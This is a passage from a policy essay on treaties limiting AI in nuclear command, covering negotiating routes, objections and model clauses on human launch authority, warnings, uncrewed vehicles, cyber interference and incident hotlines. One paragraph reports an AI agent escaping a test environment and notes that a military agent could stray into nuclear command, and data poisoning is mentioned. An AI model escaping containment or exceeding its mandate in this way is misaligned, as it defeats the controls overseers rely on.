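All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Twenty-six countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers, bringing the total to 147 of the UN's 193 members. The absence of the nuclear-armed states made consensus easier, but it also meant that no state operating a nuclear command system had agreed to the wording.

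Nuclear-armed states could hardly have agreed to the rest of the declaration. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the parties call it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately and reject what they call the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence". A nuclear-armed state could accept the request for human control on its own, but endorsing the whole declaration would mean renouncing the policy that justifies its arsenal.

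Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers despite their absence. She pointed to Britain's new inquiry into veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expanded compensation law for test victims. Even if the conference contributed to both, they concern harm from past tests, and neither required Britain or France to change how it commands its weapons or disclose where it uses AI.

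## Extending the autonomous weapons rules or writing a separate treaty

The TPNW's parties can call for human control of nuclear weapons, but only the nine states that have the weapons can put it into practice. A binding rule would therefore need to be negotiated in a forum that at least some of those states accept. Governments could add a nuclear clause to whatever the LAWS talks produce, or negotiate a separate agreement among as few as two states.

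### Six routes to an agreement

The last column of the table shows which of three things each route could regulate if its members wanted to: launch decisions by machines, software that warns or advises leaders, and uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear warheads.

| Route | Membership | Decision rule | Binding force | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear clause in a CCW instrument | 128 parties, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea | Consensus | Binding only as a protocol, and only on states that accept it | Vehicles that select targets, and perhaps a network that launches by itself; not warning or advice |
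| Commitment under the NPT | Nearly all states, but only five of the nine nuclear-armed ones | Consensus at review conferences | Political, unless the parties amend the treaty | All three |
| Agreement among the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | All five must agree | Their choice of declaration or treaty | All three |
| US–China or US–Russia agreement | Two states | Both must agree | Their choice of declaration or treaty | All three |
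| New treaty open to all | Any state that joins | The negotiators choose, and could allow votes | Binding on states that join | All three |
| Regional treaty on the model of Tlatelolco | States of one region, with a protocol for outside powers | The region's states choose | Binding on members, and on outside powers that ratify the protocol | Vehicles in the region's waters and help for foreign command systems; launch decisions and advice only through the protocol |

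The CCW and the NPT already have members and regular meetings, but a single government can block agreement in either. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* notes that the 2026 NPT conference was the third in a row to end without consensus.

A new treaty could avoid the consensus rule, but Su and colleagues consider even a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic because nuclear-armed states trust each other too little and their technology differs too much. The researchers expect more from bilateral or multilateral talks on reducing risks. Existing meetings such as the REAIM summits could develop ideas without having to adopt rules, and a UN body could start a study in which governments report the risks that worry them most.

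Two states can fit an agreement to their own forces. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972 with an agreement on incidents at sea, and again in 1989 with one on dangerous military activities. Su and colleagues suggest both as models because they regulated how forces behaved and did not limit weapons. A modern version might set rules for uncrewed underwater vehicles that come near another state's missile submarines. But nuclear-armed states usually worry about more than one rival. The United States would be reluctant to restrict its warning software in a deal with Russia that did not bind China.

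### The Tlatelolco precedent

Latin American governments have already written a rule and persuaded nuclear powers to accept it. They opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in February 1967, after less than five years of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *How Latin America helped drive nuclear non-proliferation* (2022). The treaty bans its members from testing, making or acquiring nuclear weapons. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined, and a permanent agency, OPANAL, is responsible for compliance.

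The nuclear powers promised to respect the zone and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members, but they did not have to give up any weapons. CSIS's *Latin America Has Offered a Response to Nuclear Uncertainty* describes this as winning their "elusive support" for regional arms control. They made these promises in a separate protocol, so the region could write its own rules without waiting for them. The last of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states ratified the protocol in 1979, twelve years after the treaty opened for signature.

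*Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) calls Tlatelolco "a viable alternative to today's faltering nuclear architecture" and describes a Latin American push to keep AI out of NC3. At the UN, the push has so far been more modest. Mexico's resolution 80/23 demanded human control over NC3 systems but did not ask states to keep AI out of them.

The precedent is more encouraging on procedure than on substance. The nuclear powers gave up little by promising not to attack a region they had hardly any reason to attack, but a protocol on AI would require them to change how they run their own command systems. Without such a protocol, a Latin American treaty could still bar its members from hosting relay stations or supplying software for a foreign nuclear command system that lacked human control. It could also close their territorial waters to vehicles like Poseidon. These rules would be useful,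 but they would not affect the information shown to the American or Russian president.

### The case for extending the LAWS rules

Supporters of extension can point out that eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, by adopting the guiding principles, have already agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The GGE also has a detailed draft and a mandate for 2027 and 2028, while a separate negotiation would have neither. But several governments could say that they would never have agreed to the same words for nuclear forces.

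A common standard of human responsibility would also suit the way armed forces now work. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association quote a former senior US Air Force official who said that nuclear operations require "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces". The Pentagon's plan for connecting its conventional command networks includes linking them to NC3 where appropriate. If the same officers use the same software for conventional and nuclear operations, there seems to be little reason to hold them responsible for its mistakes under two different rules. An ethics committee of the French defence ministry has already recommended clear chains of responsibility regardless of what an AI system does. Su and colleagues think that some principles for conventional weapons could apply to nuclear forces.

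However, responsibility is easier to standardise than control. The United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones. Under a single standard of control, it would have to either approve every conventional attack individually, which it refuses to do, or weaken its nuclear promise. It would be better to have the same rule on accountability for both kinds of weapon and a separate rule for each on how closely people must control it.

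The best argument for extension concerns dual-capable systems such as the B-21 bomber, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. If a LAWS protocol covered only conventional weapons, an uncrewed bomber that chose its own targets would have to follow the protocol when carrying conventional bombs but not when carrying nuclear ones. A separate ban on autonomous nuclear weapons could also leave a gap, because a state could call its vehicle conventional and fit a nuclear warhead later.

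Su and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems might have to cover every dual-capable platform. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent, since it banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of certain ranges whatever warhead they carried. Negotiators can therefore solve the problem in a separate treaty too, but governments would have to give up more than they did in 1987. Armed forces want uncrewed vehicles for many conventional tasks, and a government may refuse a nuclear rule that restricts a whole fleet of them.

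### The case for separate rules

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) takes roughly the view that a nuclear war is more likely to begin with bad information than with a machine that launches by itself. Shanahan, who had rejected the idea of an American dead hand six years earlier, considers automatic launch "relatively easy to proscribe" and worries more about AI that influences a nuclear decision without anyone noticing.

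AI could influence nuclear decisions from far outside nuclear command. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's troop movements. The summary might go into a briefing on the rival's intentions, and the briefing might affect which nuclear options the staff prepare. The president would choose among those options without knowing that AI had helped shape them. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Neither rules for weapons that select targets nor a nuclear command treaty limited to dedicated NC3 systems would cover the analyst's summary.

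Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That became harder to believe in March 2026, when the commander of American nuclear forces called AI integral to his command's mission. The commander's statement strengthens Shanahan's case for concentrating on warning and advice, because states are adopting AI for those functions first.

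The CCW's parties have never had to answer questions about deterrence. Their convention limits the harm weapons do in war, while deterrence depends on convincing an opponent that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. A rule that makes a conventional drone safer could therefore make a nuclear force less stable. For example, the draft LAWS text would have states ensure that someone can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can disable itself. If a nuclear torpedo responded to a deactivation signal, an enemy who obtained the signal could disarm it, and a government that feared this might launch earlier in a crisis.

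Shanahan also warns that if AI became good at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, the country that owns them might fear losing them and decide to fire first. Human control would not remove this danger, because a human would be making that decision, perhaps rationally. Limiting the danger would mean limiting the search for these weapons, which neither the LAWS rules nor the existing pledges attempt.

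In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, Herbert Lin of Stanford University describes another danger that begins outside nuclear command. A state might let AI attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as a threat to those forces. Strict rules for conventional autonomous weapons would reduce this risk even if they had no nuclear clause.

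Adding a nuclear clause could also derail the talks on conventional weapons. Russia and the United States already resist a binding protocol, and a nuclear clause would give all eight nuclear-armed parties another reason to block one. The talks that preceded the CCW deadlocked over nuclear weapons. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counts as supporters of a treaty would risk losing rules on weapons that armies are buying now, in return for a clause that might not apply to any nuclear weapon in service.

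Even if the LAWS talks never produce a binding treaty, they could produce a voluntary text that influences how armies test and use autonomous weapons. A dispute over nuclear forces could prevent that as well.

Su and colleagues suggest discussing human control of nuclear systems separately from the LAWS process, so that governments can talk about particular functions. The case for separation is strong for warning and advice, because extending the autonomous weapons rules would barely affect them. It is weaker for uncrewed vehicles, because the CCW's parties could close part of the gap by not exempting dual-capable vehicles from whatever they adopt, and leave nuclear doctrine to other talks.

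### Would nuclear-armed states join?

Many people who want limits on AI in nuclear command doubt that a treaty is possible. Shanahan thinks formal agreements are unlikely in the near term. Lin goes further, arguing that governments could not verify limits on AI and would have to give up useful capabilities, some of them civilian. The voting record supports this pessimism. All nuclear-weapon states opposed resolution 80/23 or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

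The US government also has a broader objection. Klare links US votes at the UN to President Trump's view that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", which makes almost any shared limit look like a handicap.

But a government that votes against a broad resolution might still accept a narrow treaty. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated support for human control, and a treaty that only banned launch decisions by machines would make that policy a legal duty. Lin writes that no serious proposal has emerged for letting a computer make the decision. That overlooks Lowther and McGiffin's plan for an American dead hand, but if Lin is right about what governments want, they would give up very little by accepting a ban.

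Governments also have a reason to negotiate soon. Su and colleagues quote Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that the military had not yet fully studied even the AI it was introducing for routine tasks. His objection may therefore disappear as the technology improves, and a government that relies on a system is unlikely to give it up.

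Su and colleagues similarly argue that banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems is an achievable first step, because they believe no such system is in operation yet. A ban on nuclear vehicles that choose their own targets might let Russia keep Poseidon if the vehicle only follows a stored route, which would make the ban easier for Russia to accept but much less useful to everyone else.

None of this helps much with warning software, which most of the pledges leave free.

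### Is AI too broad to define?

A treaty on "AI" could become absurdly broad. Lin points out that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so states could use it wherever they use computers, including in word processors that autocomplete sentences. The technology also changes quickly, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that it may have advanced by the time negotiators finish.

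If AI is only another kind of programming, as Lin observes, negotiators can regulate what a program is allowed to do and ignore how it works. For instance, a rule that a person must authorise every launch order would not become outdated when a new type of model appeared.

This works less well for advice, because the danger there depends on how reliable the program is. Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

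- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check it against known facts.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when a part will break meets most of these conditions, but software that assesses a missile warning may meet at most one, since officers could perhaps fall back on the original sensor data. But Lin also says the conditions have no common scale, so negotiators could not turn them into a score above which a system would be illegal. They could instead list permitted and prohibited uses and revise the list as the uses change.

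### Would limits prevent safety improvements?

The United States argues that AI will make nuclear weapons easier to control by agreement. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US delegation told the First Committee that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements and improve international stability". India and Japan made related arguments when they abstained on Mexico's text.

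The Pentagon continuously checks the people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as money problems, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could sort this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of someone entering a weapons site, for example by recognising how they walk. Shanahan expects AI to be valuable for weapon safety and security.

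A treaty need not restrict any of these uses, because they neither report an attack nor send a launch order. Restricting AI in early warning does involve a trade-off, because the same program may catch one false alarm and cause another. Su and colleagues add that some states fear missing a stealthy attack and may adopt more AI as a result. A total ban on AI in early warning would probably be a mistake. Requiring an independent human check would keep much of the benefit, but it would take time, and states that plan to launch on warning have very little.

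### Would pledges and national rules work faster?

States have discussed LAWS since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear decisions at a single meeting. Lin prefers self-restraint because a government can reduce the risks of its own AI without waiting for others. Fujimoto and Benz, of an American national laboratory, suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures. Su and colleagues suggest crisis hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan.

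Governments should not wait for a treaty before testing their own software. But self-restraint does little about a rival's AI, as Lin recognises. He treats the threat that an enemy might use AI to destroy a state's nuclear forces as a separate problem. He doesn't expect an agreement on that either, so he offers little remedy for it.

A treaty is also harder to drop than a pledge, because states usually have to give notice before they leave, which gives the others time to respond. Treaties can still expire, as New START did. Pledges and national rules could help prepare for a treaty by showing which commitments governments can keep.

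### Could rules on command legitimise nuclear weapons?

The last objection, from supporters of disarmament, is that a treaty requiring a human to decide on nuclear use may imply that nuclear use is acceptable as long as a human decides. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons have raised this concern in private meetings. Their doubts about the principle led the United States to remove the sentence on nuclear weapons from its political declaration on military AI.

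Zimbabwe (2025) answered this concern when it voted for Mexico's resolution. It supported the text as a demand that nuclear weapons stay under complete human control until states eliminate them, and "not as a license" to use or threaten to use them. The TPNW's parties evidently consider the two positions compatible, because their December 2026 declaration called for human control while rejecting nuclear deterrence altogether. Similarly, the law of war binds an army fighting an illegal war without making the war legal.

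Negotiators could add a statement that nothing in the treaty affects whether nuclear weapons are lawful. Supporters of the TPNW would probably want stronger language on disarmament, which could deter the states whose signatures the treaty most needs.

They also have reason to worry that a nuclear-armed government could cite its membership in such a treaty as proof that it managed its arsenal responsibly, and so resist pressure to reduce it. However, governments can already use their pledges this way without accepting any legal duty.

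## Provisions a treaty on AI in nuclear command would need

Most nuclear-armed states have already promised to keep humans in control, so a treaty would be worth negotiating for the details their pledges leave out. Since 2025 several groups have suggested what those details might be, though none has published a full treaty text.

### The proposals so far

In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago. Their declaration (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025) called on nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control of nuclear command, add secure communication lines and give leaders more time to judge whether a warning is reliable. It also proposed a "two-person rule" requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

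A second assembly met at the Vatican a year later and issued the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The declaration calls for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, but does not explain what careful integration would look like. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels and an end to cyber operations against nuclear command, without specifying whether the treaty should include them.

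The most detailed list of provisions comes from the Normandy P5 Initiative, an unofficial dialogue between experts from the five nuclear-weapon states that ran from January 2022 to December 2024. Its results appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank. The framework would be based on a political declaration, but many of its measures are specific enough to become treaty clauses.

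*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI report from March 2025 (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan), suggests a two-tier structure, with a general commitment to human control from all nuclear-armed states and rules for particular systems that governments can keep adapting.

In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented American and Chinese views side by side. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed limits on AI around nuclear systems, and Jiang also proposed a hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had publicly endorsed the ideas, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan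 (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and are better understood as confidence-building measures than as arms control.

The Institute for Security and Technology has also focused on confidence-building measures, including Catalink, a proposed crisis line for leaders whose ordinary networks have failed. In November 2026, the magazine Arms Control Today ran two features, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations* and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command*. The latter argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

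The clauses below illustrate what such safeguards might require. Their aims come mostly from these proposals, but no government or organisation has proposed the indented model wording.

### Definitions

American and Chinese experts who have discussed military AI since 2019 found that they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. The Normandy group wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to add AI to the nuclear glossary they already share. A treaty could avoid part of the problem by defining what a system does instead of what AI is:

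> "Nuclear command system" means any equipment, software or procedure that a Party uses to warn of nuclear attack, to advise on the use of nuclear weapons, or to authorise, send or carry out an order to use them.

The treaty's other clauses would then apply to any "automated system", including a simple trigger with no AI. Negotiators should also avoid technical thresholds, such as model size. Su and colleagues warn that these could quickly become obsolete as smaller models grow more capable.

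The wording includes warning and advice because a treaty limited to nuclear command and control (NC2) might leave out the sensors and networks that shape a leader's decision. Shanahan distinguishes NC2 from the wider NC3, which also covers communications.

General-purpose software is the hardest to classify. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese military built an intelligence tool in 2024 by adapting a public language model from the American company Meta. An officer could also use an ordinary model to prepare a nuclear briefing. The definition would cover that use, but probably not an analyst's earlier use of a model to summarize troop movements. A definition that included such summaries would cover much of a country's intelligence service, which no major power would accept. Shanahan's proposal to require disclosure when such material enters a nuclear briefing is more realistic.

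### A ban on launch by machine

Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but they have not formally renounced it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The Rome Declaration would forbid an automated system to make the "final decision". Jiang would stop AI from "independently" deciding to use nuclear weapons. Both phrases leave room for argument about who decided what, so a treaty should regulate what people may build:

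> No Party shall build or operate a system that can launch a nuclear weapon or order its launch without an order for that particular launch from a person with legal authority.

The word "build" matters because a state could otherwise keep a finished system switched off until a crisis.

The Normandy group suggested supporting this ban by requiring an "air gap" between launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. With no electronic connection between them, a person would have to carry the information across, and a fault or hacker in the warning software could not produce a launch order. Kimball made the same proposal to the Rome assembly. An air gap would be expensive for states whose warnings and orders travel over shared networks.

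Whether the clause would allow Russia's Perimeter system depends on how Perimeter works. If Podvig is right that officers still had to decide, the clause would allow it, including the command missiles, which would only relay a human order. If Blair is right that equipment composed the order, Russia could claim that activating the system was the human order. The words "that particular launch" are meant to exclude this argument, because an instruction to fire if certain things happen later does not order a particular launch. Russia would have to either change the system or convince the other parties that its crews can refuse to launch.

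### A positive human act

A ban on machine orders could still allow a countdown that an officer has to stop. American law already refers to "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision. A treaty could turn that policy into an obligation:

> Each Party shall ensure that every nuclear launch requires a deliberate action by a person at the time of launch, and that inaction never authorises a launch.

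British submarines would comply. Their commanders carry sealed letters in which the prime minister says what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, but the commander and crew still have to act, even if the letter is years old. American-style pre-delegation to officers would also remain legal.

The Chicago declaration's two-person rule would go further. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the officers who confirm the president's identity have no veto. The declaration says that two people should be "involved" but doesn't specify whether the second may refuse, and without that right the second person might only witness the decision.

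Leaders have a reason to resist such a right. Torges (2026) observes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that states have good incentives to adopt safeguards that protect a commander's control, such as authentication codes, but often resist safeguards that constrain the commander, who usually has to agree to them. The two-person rule would fit better in an optional protocol, which states could refuse without blocking the rest of the treaty.

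The clause cannot do much about a leader who approves whatever recommendation appears on the screen, because a single keystroke would satisfy it. Any protection against a thoughtless decision has to come earlier, in how the warning and advice reach the leader.

### Warning and advice

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin sets a minimum standard for decision-makers. They must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The Normandy group added that any probabilistic AI used to detect threats needs another source of input for comparison. It did not say how different that source must be, although a second sensor adds little if it repeats the first one's errors. A clause could combine these ideas:

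> Before any warning of nuclear attack reaches a person who can order a launch, officers shall confirm it with two sensor systems that share no equipment, data or software, and shall mark any part of the warning that an automated system produced.

Under the clause, states could still use AI in each stream of data. They could also run software like Pathfinder, which merges the streams, provided that officers could read the two sources separately, so that the merged picture would not be the only evidence. The Normandy group has called for research on redundant algorithms, which are trained on different data for the same task. These could help, although they may still share some errors.

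The United States and China might find common ground on human involvement in early warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that agreements on this could serve their shared interest in avoiding an accidental war.

But a real attack might begin by destroying the satellites. Officers would then have only radar, and the clause would forbid them to tell their leader that missiles were coming, which no government could accept. Negotiators would need an exception for warnings marked "unconfirmed". The exception would also apply whenever a satellite broke down or an enemy jammed it, and a state with only one kind of sensor would use it all the time. Even with the exception, the clause would be better than today's pledges, because the leader would know that the warning rested on a single source.

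If AI contributes to every warning, a label that only discloses AI use will appear on all of them, and officers will stop noticing it. A useful label would show which sensors detected the apparent attack, whether anyone had checked the original data, and how often the software had been wrong before.

Advice about how to respond needs its own rule:

> Software that proposes responses to an attack shall always include options without nuclear weapons, and shall not select nuclear targets.

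The first half comes from a sample declaration by Hruby and Miller. The second half follows Kimball, who wants to keep AI out of choosing targets for nuclear war plans and out of "adaptive" targeting, which changes targets during a conflict.

Kimball's rule could sometimes make a nuclear strike worse, because software that estimates blast and radiation might help a president avoid a target near a city. A rule could allow such calculations only for targets that people have already chosen, but that limit would be hard to enforce. If software ranks twenty possible targets by expected deaths and the president picks the first, the software has practically made the choice.

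### Uncrewed delivery vehicles

In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre urged the United States to seek agreements with other nuclear powers on the risks of placing nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. A ban would be difficult to word, because one covering every uncrewed vehicle would include ballistic missiles, while one limited to vehicles that select their own targets would probably allow Poseidon.

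A limit on travel time would avoid these problems:

> No Party shall deploy a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that can select its own target or travel for more than eight hours after release.

Eight hours is long enough for intercontinental missiles and ordinary cruise missiles, but not for Burevestnik's reported fifteen-hour flight or a torpedo crossing an ocean. The longer a weapon travels, the more likely the reason for launching it has disappeared. The exact figure is arbitrary, but negotiators could adjust it.

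This wording would let the United States fly the B-21 bomber without a crew on conventional missions. The bomber would need a crew for long flights with nuclear weapons, as General Rand preferred.

Russia would be the obvious obstacle. Putin presented Poseidon as a way past American missile defences, so Russia would probably demand limits on those defences in return. The Chicago declaration asked China, Russia and the United States to forgo massive investment in missile defence, but Trump has since pressed ahead with the "Golden Dome", his plan for much larger defences. A less demanding compromise would let Russia keep a small, fixed number of torpedoes and forbid any more, which would stop the spread of such weapons without removing the first ones.

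### Time to decide

Both laureates' declarations call for longer decision times, and the Rome text also asks states to move away from launch on warning. Britain, France and the United States have accepted part of the principle. Their 2022 joint paper, as Su and colleagues point out, supports procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". A treaty would have to say how much time is sufficient:

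> No Party shall maintain forces or plans that depend on a decision to use nuclear weapons within one hour of a warning of attack.

An hour is longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile, so this provision would end reliance on launch on warning. States could keep their missiles in silos with warheads attached, but could not base their strategy on firing them before an attack arrived.

The clause would constrain some states much more than others. All of Britain's nuclear missiles are on submarines, so it would give up almost nothing. The United States and Russia would have to accept that an attack might destroy their silo-based missiles, and rely on submarines and other surviving forces to retaliate. China may also become less willing to agree, because it has been filling new silos and improving its early warning.

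Lower alert levels create another problem, because a state that took its missiles off alert would need a way to put them back. In a crisis, each side might hurry to do so first, and the visible preparations could look like the start of an attack. A rule about plans, like the one above, avoids some of this because it does not require anyone to remove warheads or disable missiles, but for the same reason it is easier to break in secret.

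### Non-interference with other states' command systems

A state whose warning system is disabled by a cyberattack may conclude that an attack has begun. The proposals differ on how far to restrict cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival's system, and Jiang would forbid AI from attacking such a system autonomously. As reported, neither proposal would stop a general from ordering the same attack. The Normandy group and the Rome assembly would ban such cyberattacks altogether.

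The broader ban is better, because the state under attack cannot tell whether a person or a program started it and has the same reason to panic in either case:

> No Party shall by any means disrupt another Party's nuclear command system, or falsify the data that the system receives or learns from.

The last words cover data poisoning, the corruption of the data used to train a model. Su and colleagues suggest that states develop norms against it. The rest has a precedent in American and Soviet arms treaties, which since 1972 have forbidden interference with the satellites used to check compliance.

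AI agents make accidental violations more plausible. Gryazin cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure, and rightly says that this does not show a language model could break into nuclear command. But a military agent sent to disrupt a conventional network might reach nuclear command through a connection its operators did not know existed. The wording "by any means" would leave the agent's owner responsible for that violation.

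This wording would still allow states to spy by reading each other's data. This is a serious gap because an intruder copying files looks much like one preparing to disable the system. A ban on entering the system would close the gap, but the major powers would be unlikely to obey it.

Satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces are an even harder case. The treaty would protect them even in a conventional war, so a state could shield its whole conventional network by sending a little nuclear traffic through it. States could agree on a short list of protected satellites, but doing so would reveal to their enemies which ones matter most.

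### Fail-safe reviews

The Rome Declaration says that nuclear states must examine how vulnerable their forces are to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". The European Leadership Network article says such a review should test whether existing safeguards still work after a state adds AI, whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. States should repeat the review as the technology changes.

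> Each Party shall review its nuclear command system for faults or intrusions that could cause a launch, every two years and before adding automated software to the system, and shall report to the other Parties what it has corrected.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a simpler version in 1971, when they agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as each thought necessary. A fixed schedule and a report would be new. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also proposes independent audits, but it is not obvious who could carry them out independently, since auditors would need security clearances from the government they were auditing.

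A review might find a flaw that would take three years to repair, and an enemy might exploit it if the government reported it. Under the model wording, states would therefore report only faults they have already corrected. This keeps unrepaired flaws secret but leaves other states uninformed while the danger is greatest.

A good review result would not prove much. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. Reviews are still worth having because they can find ordinary mistakes, such as a missing backup or two sensors that depend on the same server.

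### Incidents and hotlines

Jiang worries about automated systems that respond to each other faster than people can follow. One country's defensive AI might react to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the reaction for an attack and retaliate. The hotline he proposes would let a government explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The 1971 agreement also has a notification rule. Each side must tell the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a newer model, an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" based on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. A treaty could add a duty to reply:

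> If an automated system acts in a way that could look like an attack, a Party shall immediately notify any Party that could be affected and shall answer any query about the incident within five minutes.

Experience suggests the second half would be harder to achieve. In February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, Chinese officials did not answer American calls. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

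Governments could work around this by authorising a duty officer in advance to send a few standard messages, such as "we have launched nothing" or "we are investigating". They would also have to test the line regularly and keep a backup, such as Catalink, in case networks are damaged. Because an attacker would send the same reassuring message, a hotline can support evidence from the sensors but cannot replace it.

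The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 may not cover this. The American summary describes it as a line for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, and it is unclear whether the two governments would use it for an ordinary software fault in a warning system.

### A consultative body

Someone has to receive the reports and settle disputes about what the clauses mean. Kimball suggests a standing group of governmental experts. The Normandy group proposed regular technical meetings, a meeting of senior military leaders every two years and eventually an intergovernmental agency, which could begin with training if governments objected to anything more. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, urged Trump to move discussions with China on AI in nuclear operations to the working level. A modest version would be enough to start:

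> The Parties shall meet at least twice a year in a commission that examines incidents, safety reviews and questions about how this Treaty applies.

Because the prohibitions apply to every party, Israel could accept them without confirming that it has nuclear weapons. But it could hardly submit the safety review this clause requires without acknowledging that it has a nuclear command system. The treaty could allow a state to say that it has nothing to report, but India or Pakistan might then ask to do the same.

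States without nuclear weapons would also want to take part, since they would suffer from a nuclear war. The nuclear-armed states could discuss general safety methods with them, but the NPT limits how much detail nuclear-weapon states can share. Su and colleagues suggest holding early discussions in an existing informal forum, the American-led initiative on Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. It brings together officials from more than 40 states, including nuclear-armed states outside the NPT.

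### Amendment

A treaty written for the software of 2026 will need changes, though perhaps less often than people expect. Perry World House argues that the speed at which armed forces absorb AI matters more than the speed at which AI develops, and that military adoption takes years. The two tiers proposed by Su and colleagues suit this pace. The main treaty could contain the lasting prohibitions, while an annex listed permitted and prohibited uses of software:

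> The commission shall review the technical annex every two years, and any change it proposes shall take effect after ninety days unless a Party objects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar procedure for technical changes, and its members added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019.

Here too, one objection would block a change. Majority voting would remove this veto, but the nuclear-armed states would probably refuse to join a treaty that let others rewrite the rules for their command systems. Exempting the state that objected would let the others adopt the change, but it would not bind the government whose software had caused the concern. The treaty therefore probably needs the veto, which makes the main clauses more important because they have to work even if nobody ever updates the annex.

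### Entry into force and withdrawal

None of the main proposals explains how a treaty would begin or end. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a warning against being too ambitious. It opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still waiting. A treaty on nuclear command could start with two:

> This Treaty shall enter into force once two States with nuclear weapons have ratified it, and a Party may withdraw on twelve months' notice.

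Requiring only two ratifications would let the treaty take effect early, but if the United States and Russia joined first, the United States would have to give up launch on warning while China stayed free to adopt it. The treaty could let states suspend the clause on decision time until a named rival had joined. They should not need this option for the ban on machine launch, because that ban protects a state from its own software whatever its rivals do.

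A twelve-month withdrawal notice would be longer than the NPT's three months and the same as the TPNW's. The TPNW also keeps a state bound beyond the twelve months if it is still fighting a war, an extension that nuclear-armed states would almost certainly reject. Even a long notice period offers limited protection, since a government that expected a war could secretly connect its warning software to its launch system. Keeping the two on separate hardware may delay such a government more than the notice period does, because hardware takes time to rebuild.

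### A warning with ten minutes to decide

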